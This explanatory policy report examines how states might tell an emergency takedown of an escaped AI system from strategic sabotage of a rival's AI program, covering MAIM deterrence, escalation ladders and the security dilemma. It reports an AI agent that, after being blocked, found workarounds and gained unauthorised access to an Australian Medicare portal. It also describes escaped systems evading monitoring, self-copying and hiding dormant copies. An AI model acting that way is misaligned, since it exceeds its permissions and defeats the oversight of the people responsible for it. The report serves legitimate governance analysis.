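# Telling an emergency AI takedown apart from strategic sabotage of a rival's AI program

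## What is an emergency AI takedown, and what is strategic sabotage?

An emergency AI takedown means disabling an AI system, or the hardware that runs it, to stop a loss of control, in which the people responsible for the system can no longer direct or stop it. The term applies whoever owns the system. A company can take down its own, and a government can take down one in another country. Strategic sabotage means damaging or slowing a rival's AI program to preserve or improve one's own relative power. A state could do either through a cyber operation, an interruption of the power supply or an armed strike.

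The two acts differ in motive. A country that suffers one can inspect the damage, trace the operation to its source and read the other government's public statements, but it has to infer the motive, probably in a hurry. It may conclude that the operation was a disarming strike, meant to remove its ability to compete or fight back, and retaliate against what the other side meant as a safety measure.

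### States A and B

Suppose that state A disables a large computing cluster in state B, saying that an AI system there had escaped control. B did not ask for help or agree to the operation. B is also A's closest competitor in AI, partly because of this cluster. A is the acting state, which disables the system, and B is the host state, on whose territory the system runs.

B knows who did it but not why. In some crises, it would also be unclear who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent.

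Two separate questions hide in A's statement. One is whether a system had really escaped. The other is whether A acted for that reason.

| | A system had escaped | No system had escaped |
|---|---|---|
| **A acted to stop an escape** | Emergency takedown | Emergency takedown on a false alarm |
| **A acted to weaken B** | Strategic sabotage with a true excuse | Strategic sabotage with an invented excuse |

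Proof that the escape was real would rule out the right-hand column, but B still would not know which row it is in, because a government that wanted to set B back could wait for a real accident and use it as a pretext. B would have the same problem if it had proof that nothing had escaped, since A may have sincerely believed that something had.

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines the term narrowly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the system would need the ability to undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring or copying itself to new machines. It would also need a tendency to use that ability, either because someone directed it to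 or because it was misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with what its developers or users intended. Finally, people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do harm.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The February 2026 report concluded that AI systems at the time could not operate on their own for long enough. This conclusion predates the 2026 disclosures about AI agents breaking into outside networks, so it is a weak guide to what systems can do now.

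Other definitions have a lower threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that resists shutdown on a single laboratory server could meet that definition without affecting anyone outside the laboratory. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

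In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed these definitions and found no consensus. They propose three degrees of loss of control instead. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They also warn that without a workable definition, people may raise false alarms over events that fall well short of loss of control.

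A could announce a "loss of control" in B and be correct under the Senate bill's wording, while B could deny it and be correct under the stricter definition. An incident that meets the bill's wording may still not justify disabling a cluster abroad. A has a serious case for acting on B's territory only at the upper end of the range, where containment is hard and the harm would reach other countries.

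### Superintelligence and the fear of a rival's lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed human abilities across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best people in nearly every field. Neither term has a sharp boundary.

Superintelligence could give states both motives, because it would be the hardest kind of system to bring back under control and might also give one country an overwhelming advantage over the rest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, calls this a decisive strategic advantage, which it defines as having AI systems that would by default let one state easily trample the others. A state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to act even if the rival's engineers have their AI fully under control. That reasoning underlies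 mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable one another's AI projects.

### Why the hardware matters

Disabling a building could stop an AI system, even though software is easy to copy, because frontier AI, the most capable at any given time, needs an enormous amount of computing. Developers train these models on many thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city, and a training run can last for months. Running many copies of a finished model at once also takes a lot of hardware.

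That concentration leaves AI programs exposed to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that if dangerous abilities require large training runs, those runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, says that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would be slow and very expensive.

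An emergency responder would look at much the same equipment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centers, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots as the things an escaped system would depend on. The system would need all of them to function at global scale, though some of them might be enough to keep it going locally. The response has two steps. Containment takes away the infrastructure so that the system can no longer act freely. Neutralization then removes the system itself, and must happen before anyone restores service, because a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again.

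More severe incidents call for more severe measures. At the lowest of Gruetzemacher's three levels, operators step up monitoring and isolate particular machines. At the second, they cut networks and deny the system computing power, in coordination with other countries. At the highest, they shut down power and production and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. Disabling a single cluster, as A does, therefore makes sense as an emergency measure mainly while the system still depends on that cluster. If copies have already spread elsewhere, A's action contains the system at only one site, and B still loses its hardware.

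Gruetzemacher leaves the geopolitics aside but notes that once a system has entrenched itself across borders, responders must either coordinate internationally or unilaterally violate other states' sovereignty. State A has chosen to act unilaterally.

### Preventive and pre-emptive action

Strategists have an older pair of terms for the timing of a first strike. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker strikes first because an enemy attack looks imminent. A preventive attack is a response to a more distant threat, made by an attacker that expects the balance of power to turn against it and would rather fight before that happens.

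Strategic sabotage is usually preventive. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the arrival of AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves or deny them to rivals. A state could have either aim even if its rival were not planning an attack. An emergency takedown is closer to pre-emption because it responds to an imminent danger, but that danger comes from a system that B's government may no longer control, and B may be a victim of the same accident.

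Timing is an imperfect way to tell the two apart. A could sabotage B's training run just before it finishes, when the shift in power really is imminent, and still be motivated by relative power. An emergency may also have no clear starting moment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases, so A would have to decide how many warning signs add up to an imminent danger. Acting early would give A a better chance of success but a weaker claim that it had to act at all.

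Governments have good reason to call an attack "pre-emptive" rather than "preventive", because preventive war carries more stigma and most contemporary scholars treat it as aggression. *Hitting First* (2020), a study of preventive attack in US policy, describes the dispute that followed when the 2002 National Security Strategy openly declared preventive attack an option. Some critics saw a reckless break with established doctrine, while defenders presented it as a timely adaptation of pre-emptive self-defense, which states had long accepted. B's officials will know that history, so when A describes its operation as a response to an imminent danger, they will recognize that a preventive attacker would say the same thing.

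### Mixed motives

Real governments are more likely to have both motives than only one. A may sincerely fear the AI system in B's cluster and also fear B's lead, and its fear of B's lead can change how much evidence it demands before acting against the system.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that a system has escaped, and *H* the harm to A if it has and nobody stops it. Let *C* be what A would lose by carrying out the operation, including through retaliation, and *G* the value to A of setting B back. Assume the operation would work. If A cares only about the escape, it acts when *pH* > *C*, which means when *p* > *C/H*. If A also values the setback to B, it acts when *pH* + *G* > *C*, which means when *p* > (*C* − *G*)/*H*.

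For example, if *H* is 100 and *C* is 20 (invented numbers), an A that cares only about the escape must be more than 20 percent sure of one before it acts. If weakening B is worth 15 to A, the threshold drops to 5 percent. If it is worth more than 20, A will act with no sign of an escape, which is plain strategic sabotage.

The middle case, at 10 percent, is hard to classify. A would not have disabled B's cluster without the alarm, nor would it have done so if the cluster had belonged to an ally or to a country with no prospect of overtaking A. Because the operation depended on both the alarm and the fear of being overtaken, A's leaders could sincerely call it an emergency measure, and B's leaders could justifiably call it an attack on a competitor.

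A may not have a single motive. One agency might press for the operation because of the escape while another supports it because of the race, and the leader who approves it may never have to choose between their reasons. A also gains the benefit *G* whether or not it wanted it. Even a wholly sincere takedown sets B's program back, so B can always point to something that A gained.

### The Australian Medicare incident

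An AI system has already caused a cross-border accident on its own. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicine. Anthony Albanese said at a press conference in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026) that the agent was repeatedly blocked, looked for workarounds, and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

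The government learned of it almost twelve weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the message the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

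This was far from an emergency that could justify disabling a cluster in another country. Albanese said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual, and OpenAI found no sign that the model had taken personal records or kept access. The agent was doing an ordinary research task by means nobody had authorised. It would be a deviation on the scale Stix and colleagues propose, although the wording of the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would seem to cover it.

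An AI error can also push states toward a clash without any system escaping. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts CNN's report that a US military analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. A person was supervising the model throughout, and Biddle argues that public alarm about rogue AI has distracted from dangers like this one.

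The Medicare timeline is more relevant to A and B. OpenAI took weeks to find out what its own agent had done, and the affected government relied on OpenAI to tell it. If a system in B's cluster did escape, B's leaders might first hear of it from A, after the cluster had gone down, and have no account from their own engineers to compare with A's. At the press conference in New York, one of the first questions to Albanese was whether the AI had started this itself or a state was behind it.

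## How would states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects?

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

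MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that if one state aggressively pursues sole possession of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They think the leading AI powers already face this threat, whether or not any government has said so. They recommend that governments make the threat openly and agree on limits, so that an attack on a data center does not grow into a war.

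### A danger whether or not the rival keeps control

Suppose state B is close to building superintelligence and state A is behind. The argument for MAIM begins with the claim that A's survival is at risk however B's project turns out.

If B keeps control of its system, A may end up at B's mercy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that B's AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. B could promise to use its AI peacefully, but A's survival would depend on B keeping that promise.

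If B loses control of its AI system, the system itself endangers A. Hendrycks and Khoja think the greatest risk of this comes from an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research autonomously and design their successors with very little human oversight. They also think a recursion is the most plausible route to dominance, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. Loss of control and dominance by B would therefore both come from the same activity, probably in the same buildings.

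A might not care which danger it faces if both would do it similar harm. Let *q* be the probability that B loses control, *H* the harm to A if that happens, and *D* the harm to A if B keeps control. A's expected harm is *qH* + (1 − *q*)*D*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *H* is 100 and *D* is 90. The expected harm is 91 if A puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent, and 99 if A puts it at 90 percent. A has almost the same reason to act in both cases, so its leaders do not have to settle how likely B is to lose control, a question on which experts disagree.

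This makes the case for deterrence stronger, but it also means that B could learn very little about A's motive from the fact that A attacked. The proposal's term "maiming attack" doesn't distinguish between motives either, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use it for any attack on a rival's AI project, whether an emergency takedown or strategic sabotage.

The result changes if A has less to fear from a dominant B. With *D* at 10, the expected harm is 19 when the chance of losing control is 10 percent and 91 when it is 90 percent. An ally of B might be in this position, and its decision would depend mostly on whether B's engineers could control the AI they were building. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned about a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

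### Why rivals could stop the project

A also needs a way to sabotage B's project, and it has one because B depends on large, exposed data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. B could try to fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would rather put into staying ahead.

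Iran has shown that a state can attack a data center with fairly cheap weapons. The Intercept (2026) reports that three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the Revolutionary Guard sent drones against Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging the buildings and cutting power to equipment. According to The Intercept, these were the first deliberate wartime attacks on privately owned data centers. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and it hit commercial cloud facilities in small Gulf states. A defended training cluster inside China or the United States would be a harder target, and the attacker would risk far worse retaliation.

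The argument is that if A has both the motive and the means, it will stop B's bid, and that B's leaders, expecting this, will have less reason to make the bid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the forecast that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence, by cyberattack or even by strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

The forecast holds only if A knows about the project and understands what it could lead to. A must also doubt that it can win the race, since a state that expects to win may prefer to keep racing. Some critics think governments will lack the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and that cyber commands prepare ways to disrupt it even when the stakes are low.

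### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Rung | What A does | What B would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about B's AI projects | Perhaps nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Interferes quietly, so that a project fails or disappoints | A setback that could be an ordinary technical fault |
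| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts a project or the services it relies on | An attack, though perhaps not who made it |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centers or the infrastructure that supports them | The damage, and probably the attacker |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets outside the AI program | A conflict that is no longer about AI alone |

Espionage does no damage, but A can use it to learn whether there is anything to stop and where. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, is a well-known precedent for covert sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to develop better cyber options so that leaders do not have to use missiles. On the top rung, a state might threaten assets unrelated to AI or move up the existing escalation ladders for conventional and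 nuclear conflict.

The order matters because A is supposed to use the lower rungs as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a rival that pursues superintelligence regardless of the consequences. Other states would respond with increasingly serious interventions, showing their growing alarm and willingness to go further. The rival could back down at any point. If it protected its project and refused to talk, the others would have better evidence that its intentions were hostile before they considered anything drastic.

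An emergency might leave no time to escalate gradually. If an AI system in state B had escaped control, quietly interfering with B's next training run would accomplish nothing. State A would need something that worked within hours or days, so it might go straight to an overt cyberattack or a missile strike. B would see A skip the warnings that both sides had come to expect, even though A was rushing because of the emergency.

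### How to keep sabotage from becoming war

The plan includes several measures to limit damage and reduce misunderstandings. The simplest is for states to declare their escalation ladders in advance. Nuclear rivals mapped the steps toward a launch so that neither would mistake a limited move for the start of an all-out attack, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI powers to do the same. If B knows that A would respond to a recursion with a cyberattack on the project, B is less likely to see that cyberattack as the start of a general war.

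Declaring an escalation ladder would help B judge how far A intends to go, but it might make it harder for A to convince others that a takedown was a response to a real emergency. Suppose A has announced that it will disable any project that threatens to give B a decisive lead. If A later disables B's largest cluster and says that a system there had escaped, B's officials can cite the announcement as evidence that A had another motive.

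Another measure is to build large AI data centers far from cities. A strike would still destroy equipment and endanger the staff, but it would be less likely to kill many residents, so the host government would face less pressure to retaliate in kind. The superpowers put missile silos and command posts in remote areas for the same reason during the Cold War.

Under MAIM, states would also agree not to fortify their largest AI projects, accepting that rivals could disable them. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. A good defense would have been dangerous because its owner might have thought it could strike first and survive whatever retaliation remained. Each side therefore accepted that the other could destroy it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that even rumors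 that a state was fortifying its AI projects could cause panic.

Hendrycks and Khoja worry about what A would do once it saw that it was losing the chance to interfere. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program of its own, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They object only to security measures that others could see as a drastic escalation, but it may be hard to tell which measures those are. A sealed facility with strict access controls and its own power supply would make sabotage more difficult, but a careful developer might also build one to prevent an AI system from escaping.

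Espionage gives A only a partial picture, so if A relies on it, A may attack the wrong project or mistake a consumer service for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand more openness, including inspections. They suggest that AI systems could carry out some inspections and report only whether a facility complies, which would protect trade secrets. Rivals could also set up a joint off-switch, a shutdown mechanism that they control together, to stop a dangerous project without attacking it. States would have to make the technical and political arrangements for both measures before a crisis.

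Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, since states can spy and threaten without anyone's agreement, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect the minimal form to lead to the more stable ones. They think governments will not hurry to accept inspections for their own sake, but may accept them as an alternative to spying and sabotage by rivals.

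### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM's name resembles that of mutual assured destruction (MAD), but it works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. The attacker might still destroy its target, but it would suffer too much in return for the attack to be worthwhile. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. Under MAIM, A threatens to make B's project fail before B has attacked anyone. This is closer to deterrence by denial, because B would lose what it was trying to build.

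MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in requiring AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack. Nuclear deterrence requires weapons that can survive a first strike, because a country that could lose all of them at once would have nothing left to retaliate with. Under MAIM, data centers are more like Cold War cities, which both sides left open to destruction, than like the missiles.

When the prize is large, deterrence by denial requires a high chance of stopping the project. Let *V* be the value to B of winning superintelligence, *K* the value of what B gives up by trying, and *s* the probability that A stops the project. If B cares only about these, it will try as long as (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *K*. If *V* is 100 times *K*, B will try unless A has at least a 99 percent chance of stopping it.

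Adding a punishment lowers the chance of stopping the project that A needs to deter B. If B suffers a further loss *R* whenever A acts, such as damage to other industries or to its armed forces, B tries only if (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *K* + *sR*. With *V* at 100, *K* at 1 and *R* at 50, a 66 percent chance of stopping the project is enough to deter B. Threatening targets outside the AI program, the top rung of the ladder, can therefore deter B when the threat of sabotage alone would not. But such threats move MAIM back toward deterrence by punishment, and they would be out of place in an emergency takedown, which has no reason to go beyond the dangerous system and whatever keeps it running.

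Hendrycks and Khoja do not think MAIM has to work perfectly. A threat aimed at the riskiest kinds of research might push B toward safer methods even if B kept pursuing superintelligence, and B would have to divert resources to protecting itself. They hope MAIM can hold off a destabilizing project for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. That is a shorter period than the many decades nuclear deterrence has lasted.

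The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the response "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Preemption usually means acting against an imminent attack, so "preventive" is often the better word, because B may be months or years from superintelligence and may have no plan to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja justify their term by treating the bid for dominance as the hostile act. When researchers at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", they replied that the pursuit of total dominance better fits that description, and that sabotage is self-defense against it. They concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes.

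### Red lines, ambiguity and attribution

A can deter B only if B knows roughly what would provoke A. Several critics objected that MAIM had no red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the intelligence recursion as a red line. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if, for example, a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy.

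A red line at fully autonomous AI research is more specific than one at "AGI", which they dismiss as too vacuous to shape anyone's expectations. It refers to something a developer does, which an inspector could in principle look for. However, a laboratory could move gradually from using AI systems to assist its researchers to full autonomy, handing over a few more decisions each month. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same laboratory had crossed the line.

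A recursion could also leave A almost no time to respond. One critic suggests that it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. If the recursion turned out to be faster than that, they would set the red line earlier and rely on inspections to enforce it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws use similarly vague words, such as "reasonable", and people still adjust their behavior. A precise line can even encourage a rival to go right up to it. Hendrycks and Khoja would therefore start with some ambiguity and let governments clarify their positions through regular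 talks. If the talks failed, a mild act of sabotage could signal that B had gone too far.

That last idea is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that MAIM does not depend on attribution. Nuclear retaliation requires knowing whom to retaliate against, but under MAIM, B may be deterred simply because it expects someone to ruin its project, even if it doesn't know who. That expectation gives B a reason not to start, but unattributed sabotage works less well as a warning, because B cannot act on the message if it believes its training run failed by accident or suspects the wrong country.

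An emergency takedown depends much more on attribution than sabotage does. If A wants B to treat the operation as a safety measure, A has to identify itself quickly and explain what it has done, or B's officials will have to guess. A would also need B's help to find any remaining copies of the system. A government that had built its cyber forces around deniable sabotage might be poorly prepared for this and might be inclined to keep quiet at first.

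### Two proposals to bomb data centers

MAIM is based on both the fear of losing control of AI and the fear of losing the AI race. Two other proposals are useful for comparison because each is based mainly on one of these fears, although both could lead to an airstrike on a data center.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, made his proposal in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. He believed that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and that nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay. He wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters, cap the computing power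 anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over time. There would be no exceptions for governments or militaries.

Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes to enforce the moratorium. If a country outside the agreement built a prohibited cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it, and should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium. He also asked that nobody frame the policy as a conflict between national interests.

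Many readers thought he was calling for nuclear war. He later explained that he meant conventional weapons, and that he had written bluntly because uncertainty about enforcement would be dangerous. For example, Russia might build such a cluster and promise nuclear retaliation for any attack on it. If Russia wrongly believed that the allies would back down, the two sides could end up in a war that neither expected. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly want each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge.

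Yudkowsky's strike is motivated by safety but timed like a preventive attack. He would destroy the cluster even though it might contain no dangerous system and its operators might be in full control, because an escape could be too late to stop by the time anyone saw it. The cluster's owners would have trouble recognizing the strike as an emergency measure, because no emergency would be visible.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from the competition between the United States and China. Stokes previously worked on national security in the Obama administration. His report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices facing both countries when both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to reach it, when only one has it, and when both do. Its summary recommends that American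 officials rehearse a scenario in which China is developing AGI, to work out when and how they could intervene.

Press coverage focused on military strikes, the most extreme form of intervention, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a state that is behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The article also quotes the observation that conventional munitions can destroy data centers. Stokes discusses strikes both after China has an AGI running and preventively, before it has finished one. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site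 Developpez.com, quotes his warning that such strikes would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Stokes asks Washington to plan for the decision but does not recommend the strikes.

| | Yudkowsky's proposal | Stokes's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What could lead to a strike | A large cluster that violates an international moratorium | China reaching AGI, or coming close, before the United States |
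| Whose data centers are at risk | Those of any country that breaks the rules | China's |
| What happens to the acting state's own AI program | It stops as well | It continues |
| How the host could avoid a strike | Shut down the cluster and accept the moratorium | Give up the prospect of reaching AGI first |

Stokes takes loss of control seriously. CNAS lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control among five ways AGI could affect the balance of power. But it also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That would make little sense if the main worry were whether anyone could control the technology rather than who has it.

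CNAS is also more cautious than MAIM's proponents about what a lead in AI would be worth. It says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. MAIM's case for sabotage rests on a threat to survival. Stokes doubts that the threat would necessarily be so great, but still includes strikes among the options to study. The threshold for those strikes would be AGI, a term that Hendrycks and Khoja consider too vague for a red line. CNAS also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. American planners might then have to decide on a strike without knowing whether China had reached the threshold.

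The proposal drew sharp responses in the United States and China. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said striking data centers over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened missile attacks on the American mainland.

Some of the coverage also changed the motive. The Star's headline gives the aim as stopping China from achieving AGI first. 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, from a Taiwanese broadcaster, says that Stokes wanted to prevent the technology from getting out of control. Readers of the Star would take the proposal for strategic sabotage, while readers of the Taiwanese story could take it for a safety measure. Hu holds no government post, so his threat is not a statement of Chinese policy. But in the Taiwanese account, it applies to any American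 military attack on China's data centers, with no exception for an emergency.

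## Why might the target see a disarming strike?

An emergency takedown and strategic sabotage could look the same in everything that state B's officials can observe: what state A hit and when, what tools it used, how much damage it did and who gained from it.

### What the two acts have in common

A saboteur would target B's largest cluster because B's best AI depends on it. An emergency responder might have to target the same cluster, because the system most capable of escaping is probably B's best one. The timing could match too, since an escape may be most likely just after a jump in a system's abilities, when a rival also has most to fear from B's lead.

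A probably has no separate tools for emergencies. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND surveys the ways a state might attack a rival's AI program. He notes that states have used or considered nearly all of them against nuclear programs, so B's officials would recognize them as ways to hold back a rival.

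The attacker's identity would add to B's suspicion. The foreign government most likely to notice an escape in B is one that has been spying on B's laboratories, and B's closest competitor has the strongest reason to spy on them. A neutral country would be easier to believe, but it would probably know less and might not have the means to act.

Either act would also improve A's relative position. A saboteur would have good reason to claim an emergency, since the claim is easy to make and might delay retaliation.

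### Two grounds for attack

Suppose A attacks B's AI project, and B's engineers then find that one of their systems had escaped. If A had a long-standing policy of acting abroad only against escaped systems, the escape would be a fairly good explanation for the attack. If A followed MAIM instead, the escape would explain much less, because MAIM also gives A grounds to attack a project that is under control and going well, and A had threatened to do so.

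A's choice of words might not help B tell an emergency takedown from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat. If A saw B's success that way, it could sincerely call it an emergency and announce that it had acted to remove an imminent danger to its people, even if no AI system had escaped.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many complaints about MAIM apply to the race to superintelligence itself, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could push states into attacking too early whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. A and B would indeed suspect each other anyway. But a government that adopts MAIM announces that it would use force in response to either an AI's escape or a bid for dominance, while its rivals would otherwise have to guess. A could declare separate responses to the two, though both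 might involve shutting down the same cluster.

### Sabotage that looks like an accident

A declared escalation ladder is meant to help B interpret A's attacks correctly. But covert sabotage, one of the ladder's lower rungs, works best when B mistakes it for an ordinary fault. MAIM therefore depends on B interpreting some attacks correctly and failing to notice others.

The two aims can coexist for a while. If B blames a failed training run on bad hardware, it has nobody to retaliate against, and A gains time without causing a crisis. A could attack openly only when it wanted to send a message. This stops working once B discovers a hidden operation or learns that A has a policy of conducting them.

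Suppose B's laboratories had three unexplained failures in the past year, all of them accidents. When A disables the cluster and announces an emergency, B's investigators will probably reopen all three cases. They may decide that the takedown was the fourth attack in a campaign. A will have trouble persuading them otherwise, because it would deny causing the earlier failures whether or not it had caused them.

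B could also make the opposite mistake. Disabled monitoring and strange network traffic might be early signs that an AI system is escaping, or signs of a foreign intrusion. Engineers who expected sabotage could spend the first hours looking for A's hackers while their own system copied itself elsewhere.

### The security dilemma

A and B could reach this point without either of them being aggressive. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that states that only want to be safe can still threaten each other, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, so the Germans had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

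An ability to shut down AI systems abroad could have the same effect. A might develop it because it feared that an AI would escape, but B would see that A could now disable B's AI program at short notice. If B responded by moving its computing to fortified sites, A might conclude that B was preparing a bid for dominance.

According to Jervis, the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. He called a world with both conditions "doubly dangerous" and thought that Europe before the First World War came close to it. AI programs seem to meet both conditions today, because large data centers are hard to defend and the same tools can be used for a takedown or for sabotage. When diplomats between the world wars tried to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, the French foreign minister objected that the only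 way was to inquire into the intentions of the country that held them. B would likewise have to judge its rival's intentions.

Jervis does offer one rule of thumb, that weapons and strategies depending on surprise are almost always offensive. B's officials might apply it to an operation that came without warning. But the rule would mislead them if A was responding to a real emergency and gave no warning because it feared that the escaped system was reading B's official messages and would use any warning to spread.

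How quickly a state reacts depends partly on how vulnerable it feels. A state that can survive being cheated or attacked can wait for better evidence, whereas a vulnerable one may act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could stay fairly relaxed about disturbances on the Continent, but Austria could not, because it had strong powers all around it. Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a duty to supervise smaller states, arguing that a harmful step in one state's internal affairs could disturb the peace of another. A could defend its operation with almost the same argument. British leaders rejected Metternich's doctrine, and B would probably reject A's argument too.

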